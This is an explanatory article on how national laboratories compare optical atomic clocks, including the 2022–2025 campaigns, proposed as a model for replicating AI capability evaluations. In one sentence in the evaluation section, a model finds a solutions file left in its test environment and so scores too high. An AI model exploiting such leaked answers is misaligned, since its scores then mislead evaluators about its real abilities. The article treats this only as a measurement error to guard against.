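# Comparing optical clocks between laboratories as a model for replicating AI capability evaluations

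## What clock comparisons and AI evaluations measure

In an interlaboratory comparison, or round-robin, several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results. National measurement institutes test their best atomic clocks this way because no more accurate clock exists to check them against. Organisations that measure what AI models can do have a similar problem. When two of them test the same model and report different scores, there is no reference test to settle which score is right.

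Most instruments can be checked against a more accurate reference. An inspector checks a greengrocer's scale with a set of weights, a calibration laboratory has checked those weights against better ones, and so on up to a standard kept by a national institute. *Traceability* means that an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, links a result to a reference. *The Silent Benefactor* (2025), an essay on metrology, the science of measurement, gives an everyday example of the result: a kilogram of potatoes has the same mass in South Africa as in China. At the top of the chain, where there is no better reference, the institutes keep their standards accurate and consistent by regularly comparing them with one another, according to the essay.

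### Kinds of error

Suppose a post office scale reads 2.00 kg for a parcel, with a *standard uncertainty* of 0.01 kg. The standard uncertainty is the expected spread of the result, stated as one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true mass lies within 0.01 kg of the reading about two times in three. The *fractional uncertainty* is the standard uncertainty divided by the value, here 0.005, or 5 parts in a thousand.

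*Statistical error* is random scatter between readings, as when a scale's display flickers between 1.99 and 2.01. Averaging reduces it, and the average of a hundred independent readings varies a tenth as much as a single reading. *Systematic error* shifts every reading in the same direction. A scale with a badly set zero reads 50 grams heavy each time, and a thousand readings on that scale will not reveal the error. Laboratories therefore draw up an *uncertainty budget*, which lists every known source of error and the size they assign to each. A budget can't account for sources of error that the laboratory hasn't identified.

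*Repeatability* is how closely the results agree when one clerk weighs a parcel ten times on the same scale. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when ten different post offices weigh it. If repeatability is good but reproducibility is poor, the offices usually have different systematic errors, which none of them could have found alone. In an interlaboratory comparison, the organiser sends the parcel to all ten offices, tabulates their results and judges each office against a mass called the *reference value*.

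### Optical clocks and the caesium second

The frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes per second, measured in hertz. Atoms of the same kind all absorb radiation at the same sharply defined frequencies. An *optical clock* takes its rate from light at one very precise frequency that a chosen atom or ion (an electrically charged atom) absorbs.

*Optical Clocks*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a single-ion clock works. Scientists trap and cool the ion, shine laser light on it for about a second, and check whether it has absorbed light and jumped to a higher energy state. They repeat this with slightly different colours of light to tune the laser closer to the frequency the ion absorbs. Other optical clocks hold thousands of atoms in a lattice of laser beams and average over all of them. Light oscillates too fast for electronics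 to count, so physicists use a frequency comb, invented in 1999, to convert the laser's frequency to a microwave frequency that electronics can handle.

The second is still defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the microwave radiation from one transition in the caesium-133 atom, according to *SI unit*, a reference page of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The definition dates from 1967, and metrologists want to replace it by 2030, as Ruher (2026) reported in *La seconde va être redéfinie d'ici 2030*. The best caesium clocks are fountains, in which lasers toss a cloud of very cold atoms upwards and microwaves probe them in flight.

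*Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second* (2023) puts the fractional uncertainty of the best caesium clocks at one or a few parts in 10^16. Optical clocks reach parts in 10^18, about a hundred times better. A clock with an error of 1 part in 10^16 would be off by one second after some 300 million years, and one with an error of 1 part in 10^18 after more than 30 billion years.

Much of the advantage comes from the higher frequency. Strontium, a common choice for optical clocks, absorbs light at about 429 trillion hertz, so the light completes nearly 47,000 cycles for each cycle of the caesium microwaves. An error of one hertz is one part in 429 trillion for strontium, compared with one part in 9 billion for caesium.

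Optical clocks measure time more accurately than the caesium clocks that define it, which Scientific American's *Is It Time to Redefine Time?* describes as something of a paradox. To state an optical clock's frequency in hertz, a laboratory has to count cycles of light per caesium second, and nobody can produce a caesium second to better than about 1 part in 10^16.

Much of a lutetium clock's accuracy is lost when its frequency is expressed in hertz. Arnold, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lu+ optical frequency references with accuracy verified at the 19th digit*, describe two lutetium-ion clocks in Singapore, each with an uncertainty budget totaling about 1 part in 10^19. *Absolute frequency measurement of a 176Lu+ (3D1) standard against the NRC-FCs2 fountain* (2026) gives the frequency of a lutetium clock from the same university as 353,638,794,073,800.332 Hz, with an uncertainty of 0.091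 Hz. That uncertainty is 2.6 parts in 10^16, more than two thousand times larger than the two clocks' budgets.

Measuring for longer improves accuracy only somewhat. In *88Sr+ optical clock with 7.9×10−19 systematic uncertainty*, Lindvall, Fordell and colleagues (2025) measured their clock against International Atomic Time, the worldwide time scale, for ten months. They reached an uncertainty of 9.8 parts in 10^17. To their knowledge this was the most accurate optical frequency measurement up to then, but the uncertainty was still over a hundred times larger than the clock's own systematic uncertainty. The definition of the second now limits such measurements, as BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the Redefinition of the Second* acknowledges, and better technology alone will not remove the limit.

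A laboratory can avoid using the hertz by dividing the frequency of one optical clock by that of another. The unit cancels, leaving a pure number called the *frequency ratio*. *Frequency Ratio Measurements with 18-digit Accuracy Using a Network of Optical Clocks* (2020) explains that caesium limits the accuracy of any value in hertz, while the accuracy of a ratio can approach that of the two optical clocks themselves.

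Laboratories can also use ratios to test a clock without a better one. Two clocks that use the same kind of atom should have a ratio of exactly 1 once each laboratory has corrected for the disturbances in its own apparatus. Arnold and colleagues therefore treat an uncertainty budget as a prediction that an experiment can refute. The largest entry in their budget is a magnetic shift of about 1,384 parts in 10^19, which they correct for and believe they know to within 0.15 parts in 10^19. After 200 hours of comparison, their two clocks differed by 0.1 parts in 10^19, with a statistical uncertainty of 5.7 and a systematic uncertainty of 1.0 in the same units.

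The prediction held, but the test was less precise than the uncertainty budget and could not have exposed an error of, say, 2 parts in 10^19. It also could not have exposed an error common to both clocks, which would cancel in the ratio. When two clocks disagree, the ratio alone does not identify the faulty one. Partly for that reason, Lindvall, Pizzocaro and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated international comparisons between optical clocks connected via fiber and satellite links*, compared ten clocks in six countries at once. Using more clocks and more than one kind of link makes it possible to see which one disagrees with the rest.

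### What an AI capability evaluation consists of

An AI capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text in response to its input. *Best Practice* defines an evaluation as a set of tasks given to a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union work on AI testing, wrote the document for outside evaluators. Many people call such a set of tasks a *benchmark*, particularly if it is published.

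To test how well a model repairs software, a hypothetical evaluator collects 100 programs, each with a fault and an automatic check that passes once the fault is gone. For each program, the model receives a *prompt*, the written instructions and material it has to work from. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator runs it inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model continues from there.

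The evaluator also limits the number of attempts, or *trials*, at each task and the number of *tokens*, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. A larger token limit gives the model more room to reason, try things out and correct its mistakes. The automatic check is enough to score software. If the model repairs 60 of the 100 programs, its score is 60%. For long written answers, evaluators often have a second language model grade the work against written criteria. All these choices, from the tasks to the scoring, make up the *evaluation protocol*.

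The terms used for the parcel also apply to this score. If the 100 programs are a random draw from a large stock of similar ones, the standard uncertainty of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many programs. This figure covers only the statistical part of the uncertainty. If someone has left a file with the solutions in the test environment and the model finds it, the score is too high on every run, much like the readings from the scale with the badly set zero.

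*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, for instance by rewording the prompt or changing the tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that an evaluator who skips this step can badly underestimate a model. Too much elicitation on the same tasks produces a prompt that fits those tasks and little else, so the network wants evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another.

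Elicitation also complicates comparison. Under the network's guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model compared, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. This suggests two designs for comparisons between laboratories. In a *fixed-protocol test* every laboratory uses the same evaluation protocol, and in a *free-protocol test* each uses the one it thinks best.

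### A frequency and a score

A clock laboratory and an AI evaluator each report a number with an uncertainty, but the numbers represent different kinds of quantity. The frequency of a clock transition is defined for an undisturbed atom. No laboratory has such an atom, so each measures the disturbances in its own apparatus and corrects for them. One team's trap may be warmer than another's or sit in a stronger magnetic field, but the corrected frequencies should agree within their uncertainties. *International Optical Clock Comparison Using the European Optical Fiber Network* (Pizzocaro, Zyskind and colleagues, 2026) compared ytterbium-ion clocks that British and German institutes had built independently. Both institutes were measuring the same frequency, so if the clocks had disagreed by more than their uncertainties allowed, someone would have had to look for a mistake.

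A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows and how they count successes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a set on each attempt. Three evaluators could report different scores for it without any of them making an error or the model behaving differently. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report about 30%. One who allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds will report about 83%, and one who requires most of the five to succeed will report about 16%.

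An AI evaluation score is the percentage of tasks a model completes in one particular collection, so it has no unit. Replacing the twenty easiest tasks with harder ones would lower the score even though the model hadn't changed. A rise from 50% to 60% may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 80% to 90%. Without a baseline, such as how people do on the same tasks, it is unclear whether even 10% is a strong or a poor result. A frequency ratio is also a pure number, but it compares two quantities in the same unit, and anyone with clocks that use the same two kinds of atom can measure it again.

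Metrologists do measure some quantities that are defined by the measurement procedure, called *procedure-defined quantities*. In a Rockwell hardness test, for example, a machine presses a tip of prescribed shape into a metal with a prescribed force, and the depth of the dent determines the hardness number. Rockwell hardness does not exist apart from this procedure, but it is still useful because everyone follows the procedure.

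An AI score under a completely fixed protocol is much like a clock measurement. If two laboratories ran the same protocol on the same model, a disagreement between them could mean that one had made a mistake. However, it is hard to ensure that both are testing the same model. Caesium atoms are all identical, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that different providers can serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities. People also rarely want to know the score for its own sake. They want to know about the *measurement construct*, the ability the test is supposed to capture, such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can measure directly.

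A clock comparison involves uncertainty budgets, corrections, links between laboratories, simultaneous runs, statistics for combining the results, and rules for deciding that a clock is at fault. Some of these may work only because the hertz is the same in every laboratory, while others may not need a shared unit at all. Which ones need a shared unit, and what can AI evaluators use in their place?

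## How two distant optical clocks are compared

An optical clock outputs a beam of laser light. To compare clocks in two cities, physicists have to transfer the frequency of one beam to the other clock without changing it by more than about 1 part in 10^18. Much of the work goes into this connection, and several of the standard checks test only the connection.

### From the atoms to the other laboratory

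The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in London and PTB, the German national metrology institute in Braunschweig, both run strontium clocks. About 2,150 km of optical fibre connects the two laboratories through Paris. Each laboratory tunes a laser, called the *clock laser*, to its strontium atoms. An optical cavity (a pair of mirrors a fixed distance apart) keeps the laser's frequency steady between corrections.

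The clock laser is red, and red light fades quickly in glass fibre. Fibre loses the least light in the infrared, at around 194 trillion hertz, so each laboratory sends light at that frequency from a second very stable laser. *Universal formalism for data sharing and processing in clock comparison networks* (Lodewyck, Le Targat and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole chain, which runs from the atoms to the clock laser, through a frequency comb to the infrared laser, down the fibre, and then through the same parts in reverse to the other clock.

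The comb has to relate red light to infrared light. It is a laser whose light consists of many sharp lines, equally spaced in frequency. Line number n has the frequency n × s + o, where s is the spacing and o is an offset common to all the lines. When the comb and another laser shine on the same detector, their combined light pulsates at the difference between the laser's frequency and that of the nearest line. This *beat* is slow enough for electronics to count. If the lines are 1 billion hertz apart, the strontium laser lies next to line 429,228 and an infrared laser at 194.4 trillion hertz lies next to line 194,400. The ratio of their frequencies is therefore very close to 429,228/194,400, and the offset and the two beats determine the small correction.

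The electronics that count the beats need their own time signal, often from GPS, which is far less accurate than the clocks. This inaccuracy hardly affects the comparison, because a beat's frequency is typically a millionth of the laser's or less. Lodewyck and colleagues point out that an error of 1 part in 10^13 in the beat changes the ratio by only about 1 part in 10^19.

Combs add very little uncertainty. Pizzocaro and colleagues put the errors from combs below 1 part in 10^18. *Frequency Ratio Measurements with 18-digit Accuracy Using a Network of Optical Clocks* reports that two combs of different design, run side by side in Boulder, Colorado, agreed to 5 parts in 10^19.

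Warming and vibration change the fibre's length, which shifts the frequency of the light inside and would add a large uncertainty to the comparison if nobody corrected it. To cancel the shift, the far end reflects some of the light back, and the sending laboratory compares it with the light it sent out. Half of the round-trip shift comes from the outward journey, so equipment at the sending end shifts the outgoing light by that amount in the opposite direction. Repeater stations and amplifiers along the way restore the signal. Lindvall and colleagues found that the European links, which partly share their fibre with internet traffic, added an uncertainty of less than 1 part in 10^18 after 1,000 seconds of averaging.

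The frequency ratio of the two clocks is the product of all the ratios along the chain:

ν_A/ν_B = (ν_A/ν_1) × (ν_1/ν_2) × (ν_2/ν_B)

Here ν_A and ν_B are the frequencies of the clocks, and ν_1 and ν_2 are those of the infrared lasers. The infrared lasers drift by far more than the error of either clock, but their frequencies cancel in the product if all the laboratories measure at the same moment. In the 2022 comparison of ten clocks, the laboratories on the fibre network recorded data every second, synchronised to Coordinated Universal Time. Ten clocks make 45 pairs, and calculating each ratio by hand would risk mistakes. In the scheme of Lodewyck and colleagues, each laboratory publishes one stream of numbers per device in a common format and decides which of its own data are valid. Anyone can then calculate the ratio of any two clocks in the network.

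Finland and Japan had no fibre connection to the others in 2022, so their clocks took part by satellite. In a satellite comparison, each laboratory converts its optical frequency to a microwave one and compares it with the signals its GPS receiver picks up. Lindvall and colleagues put the satellite link's uncertainty at 1 part in 10^15 divided by the number of days measured, or 1 part in 10^16 after ten days. This improvement depends on an unbroken measurement, but optical clocks often stop, so hydrogen masers, which are microwave oscillators that run continuously, bridged the gaps. This added some uncertainty. The satellite ratios had total uncertainties between about 0.9 and 3.7 parts in 10^16. The international fibre ratios had uncertainties of 2 to 3 parts in 10^17, nearly all of which came from the clocks.

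### The gravity correction

According to general relativity, a clock runs faster the higher it stands. For a small height difference h, the fractional change in frequency is gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c the speed of light. For one metre:

gh/c² = (9.81 × 1) / (299,792,458)² ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16

One metre of height therefore shifts an optical clock by about the total uncertainty of the best caesium clocks. The strontium clock in the Boulder network is 18.6 metres lower than the ytterbium and aluminium-ion clocks, so the formula gives a difference of about 2.0 parts in 10^15. The team corrected the ytterbium/strontium ratio by 2.05 parts in 10^15, using a geodetic survey that included the heights of the atoms above the floor markers. Without this correction, the error would have been about 300 times the ratio's final uncertainty.

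Surveyors can measure the height difference between clocks at one site directly, to within a few millimetres. For clocks at distant sites, physicists need the difference in *gravity potential*, the energy it takes to lift one kilogram from one place to the other. Surveys and satellite data give a difference of 667.30 m²/s² between NPL and PTB, equivalent to about 68 metres of height, with an uncertainty of 0.29 m²/s². That adds 3.3 parts in 10^18 to the uncertainty of any fibre comparison between the two institutes, more than the fibre and the combs contribute combined.

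### What the laboratories share

Clock comparisons can use several kinds of shared reference, the most obvious being the SI second. In *Towards Adoption of an Optical Second*, McGrew, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured the frequency of a ytterbium clock in Boulder against an average of standard clocks in several countries, which BIPM publishes every month. They made 79 runs over eight months. Another laboratory can compare its own ytterbium clock with their value in hertz years later, without any link between the two laboratories. However, the value has an uncertainty of 2.1 parts in 10^16, about as large as for the lutetium clock.

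Calculating a ratio from frequencies in hertz, a unit defined by caesium, also makes it less accurate. When McGrew and colleagues calculated the ratio of ytterbium to strontium from published values in hertz, the uncertainty was 2.3 parts in 10^16. The average of the direct optical comparisons available at the time had an uncertainty of 0.5 parts in 10^16. Aeppli, Arthur-Dworschack and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10^-18*, have since measured the same ratio directly to 3.1 parts in 10^18, an uncertainty about 75 times smaller than that of the ratio calculated from hertz. Bodine, Deschênes and colleagues (2020), in *Optical atomic clock comparison through turbulent air*, call it critical for such comparisons to keep any caesium-based timescale out of the measurement. They timed their electronics with the pulses of the combs instead.

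Laboratories also share a list of recommended frequencies. *Updates to the CIPM list of standard frequencies* (2025), from the international committee for time and frequency (CCTF), gives strontium-87 a frequency of 429,228,004,229,872.992 Hz, with an uncertainty of 1.7 parts in 10^16. Physicists mostly use these values as reference points, since it is easier to report that a ratio lies 3 parts in 10^17 above the recommended one than to compare nineteen digits. An error in a recommended value doesn't affect the measured ratio, but it does matter when someone uses the list to judge a clock. Such errors are possible because the values come from a combined analysis of earlier measurements, which may have been wrong.

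The third shared reference is a gravity potential close to that of sea level, which metrologists have set at 62,636,856.00 m²/s². Each laboratory corrects its clock to this potential. The value is a convention, and another would work equally well if every laboratory used it.

The clocks can also share a laser. Aeppli and colleagues locked one laser to a very cold silicon cavity and sent its light through 3.6 km of fibre to stabilize the clock lasers of all three Boulder clocks. This made the comparison two to three times more stable than with their earlier systems. The cavity's frequency is arbitrary and drifts, but it cancels in the ratios between the clocks' frequencies.

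The SI second is the only unit among these four references, and the most accurate comparisons do not use it. They rely instead on the fact that all undisturbed atoms of one kind have the same frequency.

### What the checks can detect

If two clocks use the same kind of atom, the ratio of their frequencies should be exactly 1 after all corrections. A different result means that something is wrong with one of the clocks, the link or the gravity correction. The smallest error the test can reveal depends on the link. In 2022 NPL and PTB compared their ytterbium-ion clocks by satellite, and the result agreed with 1 within an uncertainty of 2.8 parts in 10^16. A year later the same two institutes used fibre and obtained 0.9999999999999999929, with an uncertainty of 7.7 parts in 10^18, so the second test could detect errors 36 times smaller. That uncertainty is still larger than the 5 parts in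 10^18 that the CCTF wants before the second is redefined. The committee's *On the actions to progress on the roadmap* (2025) noted that no two laboratories had reached that level with clocks of the same type.

Nobody knows the frequency ratio of two different atoms in advance, but laboratories can check their measurements of it against one another. If an institute in Japan and one in Colorado each have a ytterbium clock and a strontium clock, each can measure the ratio locally, and they can then compare results without a link between their clocks. Any error in a site's estimated gravity potential cancels because it affects both local clocks equally. Any other error common to both clocks at a site also cancels, so the comparison cannot detect it.

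To test a link, physicists connect the same two clocks by a second, independent route. Bodine and colleagues compared the ytterbium and strontium clocks in Boulder both through fibre and by sending laser pulses through 1.5 km of open air over the city. Turbulence and swaying buildings constantly changed the pulses' travel time, but because the pulses went both ways, the delays cancelled when the team added the two records. Over 30.5 hours on six days, the two routes differed by 4.5 parts in 10^19, with an uncertainty of 6 parts in 10^19. The agreement shows that both links worked, but it doesn't test the clocks, because an error in either clock would have changed both results equally. In the 2022 campaign, a similar comparison of fibre with satellite exposed a fault in the signal distribution at the Italian institute.

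A *loopback test* sends a laser's light through the network and back, without using the atoms, and compares it with itself, so the correct ratio is 1. Aeppli and colleagues sent light from their silicon-cavity laser out through one fibre and back through another, by way of the combs at both ends, and compared it with the strontium clock laser just before its light reached the atoms. The difference was 0.9 parts in 10^19, with an uncertainty of 1.6 parts in 10^19. A loopback test covers only the equipment in the loop. For example, an earlier one by Bodine and colleagues did not include the light paths inside the ytterbium laboratory. An error on the way out can also go unnoticed if an opposite error on the way back cancels it.

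Comparing three clocks helps to locate a fault. If the ratios A/B and A/C have both changed since the last campaign but B/C has not, the most likely explanation is a change in clock A or in the link connecting it to the other two. Aeppli and colleagues used this reasoning to trace a change since their earlier campaign to the strontium clock or the network. They could then use the loopback test to check the network separately.

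With three clocks it is also possible to estimate how much random noise each one contributes, although every measurement involves two. If the clocks fluctuate independently, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each ratio is the sum of the variances of its two clocks. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for clock A is:

σ_A² = ½ (σ_AB² + σ_AC² − σ_BC²)

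Aeppli and colleagues found in this way that, at one second of averaging, the aluminium-ion clock contributed 3.75 parts in 10^16 of noise, the ytterbium clock 1.00 part, and the strontium clock 0.85 parts. These figures don't include any constant error in a clock, because a constant error produces no fluctuation.

### Why a closed loop can hide a wrong clock

Three clocks give three ratios, and it is tempting to multiply them together and see whether the product is 1. Suppose clock A runs at ν_A(1 + a), where ν_A is the correct frequency of its atoms and a is a constant fractional error. Clocks B and C have errors b and c. If the laboratories measure all three ratios at the same time, they get:

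R_AB = ν_A(1 + a) / ν_B(1 + b)

R_BC = ν_B(1 + b) / ν_C(1 + c)

R_CA = ν_C(1 + c) / ν_A(1 + a)

Each of a, b and c appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so R_AB × R_BC × R_CA = 1 whatever their values. Clock A could be wrong by one part in a thousand and the product would still be exactly 1. An error in a laboratory's height also cancels, because it has the same effect as an error in that laboratory's clock.

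Errors in the links may not cancel. If the link between A and B multiplies the ratio by (1 + p), and the other two links by (1 + q) and (1 + r), the product is about 1 + p + q + r. A loop that fails to close therefore points to a bad link or an arithmetic mistake. Detecting a bad link this way requires three separate links. The European fibre network is a star centred on Paris, and if all three ratios use the same three lines to the centre, constant errors in those lines also cancel.

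The loop becomes a test of the clocks when the three ratios come from different clocks or different times, because the errors then differ from one ratio to the next. McGrew and colleagues tested a loop from caesium to ytterbium to strontium and back to caesium. They used averages of seven measurements of ytterbium in hertz, six direct optical measurements of the ytterbium/strontium ratio and seventeen measurements of strontium in hertz, from laboratories around the world. The loop failed to close by 0.8 parts in 10^16, with an uncertainty of 2.4 parts in 10^16. The test would have revealed an error in one of the three averages if it were large enough compared with that uncertainty, but an error common to all caesium clocks would still have cancelled.

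A similar loop of optical clocks could be about fifty times more sensitive. Researchers in Boulder have measured aluminium against strontium with an uncertainty below 5 parts in 10^18. *Interspecies clock comparison below 5 × 10^-18 uncertainty with a transportable clock* (Vishwakarma, Nosske and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement at PTB of the ytterbium ion against strontium, also below that uncertainty, and notes that one more ratio, aluminium against the ytterbium ion, would complete the loop.

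### Carrying a clock between laboratories

The remaining option is to move a clock. A transportable clock serves as a travelling standard, like the parcel that goes from one post office to the next. If T is the travelling clock, the ratio of the two stationary clocks is:

R_AB = R_AT × R_TB

The laboratories measure R_AT at the first site and R_TB at the second. They need to know only the local height differences, which are easy to measure, and not the difference in gravity potential between the sites. They also don't need a link between the sites. The travelling clock doesn't have to be accurate, because a constant error cancels, but its frequency must be the same after the journey as before.

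*International comparison of optical frequencies with transportable optical lattice clocks* (Amy-Klein, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison of four strontium clocks from three institutes in spring 2023. The Japanese institute RIKEN flew a transportable clock to Britain, and PTB sent another by road in an air-conditioned trailer. At NPL the team compared both with the stationary clock there and, through the fibre, with the stationary clock at PTB. They then drove both transportable clocks to PTB and compared them with its stationary clock. The frequency ratio between the two transportable clocks agreed at the two sites, so the journey was unlikely to have changed either clock. Measuring the ratio of NPL's stationary clock to PTB's with the transportable clocks gave the same uncertainty as measuring it through the fibre.

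The team also used the clocks to measure the difference in gravitational potential between NPL and PTB. They had compared each travelling clock with PTB's stationary clock twice, once from NPL through the fibre and once on site at PTB. The change between the two comparisons depends on the potential difference, which they calculated as 668.00 m²/s². The uncertainty was 0.37 m²/s², equivalent to less than 4 cm of height. Surveys and satellite data gave 667.30 m²/s², which agrees reasonably well. As with the two links in Boulder, the agreement between the routes was little evidence that the stationary clocks were accurate. Pizzocaro and colleagues later reported that a laser problem had probably lowered the frequency of PTB's stationary clock by several parts in 10^17.

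Transportable clocks have improved considerably since then. Vishwakarma and colleagues compared PTB's trailer clock with a stationary ytterbium-ion clock in four campaigns over nearly two years. Between campaigns, the trailer left for an inspection and for measurements elsewhere, and the team replaced a faulty laser. They remeasured the clock's height after every move. The average of each campaign was within 3 parts in 10^18 of the overall result, about the level at which uncertainty about gravity limits comparisons by fibre.

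In autumn 2024 PTB took a different transportable clock, based on a single ytterbium ion, to VTT, a research centre in Finland. Finland's clock had taken part in the 2022 campaign only by satellite. VTT reported more than 670 hours of good data from the visit and expected a statistical uncertainty below 1 part in 10^17, at least ten times smaller than in the satellite comparisons.

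## What the clock comparisons of 2022 to 2025 found

Three large campaigns between 2022 and 2025 used these methods on some of the best clocks in Europe, Japan and the United States. Many of the clocks agreed as closely as their uncertainty budgets predicted. Others disagreed by more than predicted, some by a factor of ten or more, and nobody has found the cause of several of these disagreements.

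### 2022: ten clocks in six countries

The 2022 campaign, part of a European project called ROCIT, ran for 45 days from 20 February. Its ten clocks used five kinds of atom or ion. Their stated systematic uncertainties ranged from 2.5 parts in 10^18, for an indium-ion clock in Braunschweig, to 1.1 parts in 10^16, for a ytterbium clock in Japan. Fibre linked Paris to Turin and Braunschweig, but the line to London had gaps that spring, so the two British clocks were compared with the others by satellite. Lindvall and colleagues published 38 ratios, selected to show both where the clocks agreed and where they didn't.

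They measured five of these ratios by both fibre and satellite. The results agreed for the two ratios between Paris and Braunschweig, but differed by about 4 parts in 10^16 for the three that involved the ytterbium clock in Turin. Since the fibre results looked sound, the team suspected the equipment that carries the clock's signal to the satellite receiver in Turin. A comparison with caesium fountains had shown the same problem. The Italian institute tested the equipment repeatedly over the following months, but it worked normally each time and the institute never identified the fault.

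One of the affected ratios had the smallest stated uncertainty of any satellite result in the campaign, 8.8 parts in 10^17. It was off by more than four times that amount. The team declared every satellite result from Turin unreliable, but could still compare Turin's clock with the Japanese one through a third clock in Braunschweig, linked to Turin by fibre and to Japan by satellite. The two ytterbium clocks agreed in that comparison, with an uncertainty of 1.7 parts in 10^16.

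The strontium clocks in Paris and Braunschweig should have had a frequency ratio of exactly 1. The team measured it over the fibre link as 1.000 000 000 000 000 146(21), where the brackets give the standard uncertainty in the last digits. The clocks therefore differed by 1.46 parts in 10^16, about seven standard uncertainties. The satellite comparison of the same clocks gave almost the same difference, 1.4 parts in 10^16, but its uncertainty was 1.2 parts in 10^16, so on its own it would have given the team no reason to think that anything was wrong.

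The Paris clock was off by a similar amount in its ratios with other clocks, and its frequency varied more from day to day than the team expected. Lindvall and colleagues concluded that it may have run low by as much as 2 parts in 10^16, although its stated systematic uncertainty was only 1.7 parts in 10^17. Later measurements suggested that the Braunschweig clock had run low by a few parts in 10^17, roughly ten times its stated uncertainty. Correcting for this would make the gap between the two clocks larger.

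In one case the clock was probably right and the reference value wrong. The team compared its ratios between different atoms with values from a 2021 analysis of all published measurements. Every ratio involving Finland's strontium-ion clock differed from the 2021 value by a little over 2 parts in 10^15, but other recent measurements of the same ion agreed with the clock. The ion's recommended frequency, which rested almost entirely on a single measurement in hertz, now appears to have been wrong by about twice its uncertainty of 1.3 parts in 10^15.

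The team could not tell from the 2022 data alone whether the Braunschweig strontium clock or the reference value was wrong. They published the clock's ratios without a correction and added a warning.

### 2023: seven clocks joined by fibre

The next European campaign ran for 65 days from 24 February 2023. By then the line between London and Paris was working, so fibre connected all seven clocks at the four institutes. Pizzocaro and colleagues reported 11 ratios between six of the clocks, with uncertainties from 7.7 parts in 10^18 to 6.1 parts in 10^17.

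The comparison between the ytterbium-ion clocks at NPL and PTB, which agreed, had the smallest of those uncertainties. It was the strictest test that independently built clocks in different countries had yet passed. Checking the two laboratories' estimated systematic uncertainties, 2.2 and 2.7 parts in 10^18, would still have required a stricter test. Most of the comparison's uncertainty was statistical, so a longer run would have made it stricter.

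In 2022 the ratio of PTB's ytterbium-ion clock to Turin's ytterbium clock, measured by fibre, was 1.238 909 231 832 259 569(26). A year later the same two clocks gave the same nineteen digits, with an uncertainty of 27 in the last two places. The exact match was partly luck, because random noise alone could have changed the last two digits. But the agreement is good evidence that Turin's clock had been working in 2022 and that the fault lay in its satellite equipment.

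Pizzocaro and colleagues withheld all ratios involving the seventh clock, PTB's strontium clock, because nobody could work out afterwards exactly how far its laser problem had shifted the frequency. The group that built the indium-ion clock had earlier applied a correction to the strontium clock's 2022 data. Pizzocaro and colleagues decided against this because it would add no independent information to the ratios they already had. If physicists adjust a clock until it agrees with other clocks, they can't then use it to check them. The team did use the strontium clock's data to judge how noisy the other clocks were, since it was the steadiest in the network and they did not expect the shift to affect its short-term noise.

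The Paris group ran a mercury clock this time instead of a strontium one. In campaigns between 2018 and 2020, some of the clock's results had disagreed with an earlier measurement by up to 2.5 parts in 10^16, or four standard uncertainties, and the group never established why. Before relying on the 2023 data, they revised several of the clock's corrections. Its ratios then agreed with earlier direct measurements and with the reference values to within two standard uncertainties.

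### 2025: the Boulder ratios

Between 16 January and 21 March 2025, researchers in Boulder compared a ytterbium clock at NIST with a strontium clock at JILA, a nearby institute that NIST runs jointly with the University of Colorado. They did so on 13 days, and NIST's aluminium-ion clock joined on nine of them. Aeppli and colleagues obtained three ratios:

| Clocks compared | Frequency ratio | Fractional uncertainty (parts in 10^18) |
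|---|---|---|
| Aluminium ion / strontium | 2.611 701 431 781 462 7101(58) | 2.2 |
| Aluminium ion / ytterbium | 2.162 887 127 516 663 6674(70) | 3.2 |
| Ytterbium / strontium | 1.207 507 039 343 337 7230(37) | 3.1 |

Apart from tests of physical symmetries, the team considers these the most precise measurements of any physical quantity.

The same collaboration had measured the same three ratios about seven years earlier. Both ratios involving strontium had since changed by about 1 part in 10^16, or 14 standard uncertainties of the difference. The aluminium/ytterbium ratio had changed by 1.6 parts in 10^17, or 2.4 standard uncertainties. If every stated uncertainty were correct, a difference of at least 2.4 standard uncertainties would occur by chance about once in sixty comparisons, and one of 14 essentially never. At least one of the two campaigns must have had an undetected error of about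 1 part in 10^16. The pattern suggested that the error came from the strontium clock or the network that served it.

The researchers had noticed the problem during test runs in 2024 and planned the 2025 campaign around it. They found no significant error in the network with a loopback test, though the loopback test in the earlier campaign had left out the equipment that was only at JILA.

They also disturbed each clock on purpose while the other two ran normally. If a laboratory corrects properly for an effect, enlarging it should not change the corrected frequency. On 28 February the JILA group roughly doubled the magnetic field around the strontium atoms, which increased the magnetic shift from 1.4 to 5.7 parts in 10^16. After correction, the ratios matched those of the other days. Changing the depth of the strontium lattice or letting the aluminium ion move more energetically did not change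 the corrected ratios either.

The largest correction to the strontium clock, about 50 parts in 10^16, is for thermal radiation from the surroundings. On 4 March the group cooled the apparatus from 22.1 °C to 19.6 °C, which changed the correction by about 2 parts in 10^16. The ratios still agreed to within 4 parts in 10^18, so the experiment tested the correction to about one part in 50. One fiftieth of the whole correction is 1 part in 10^16, so an error as large as the discrepancy could only just have gone undetected. The budget gives the correction an uncertainty a hundred times smaller than that, but this figure comes from thermometers and data on the strontium atom, not from the comparison with other clocks.

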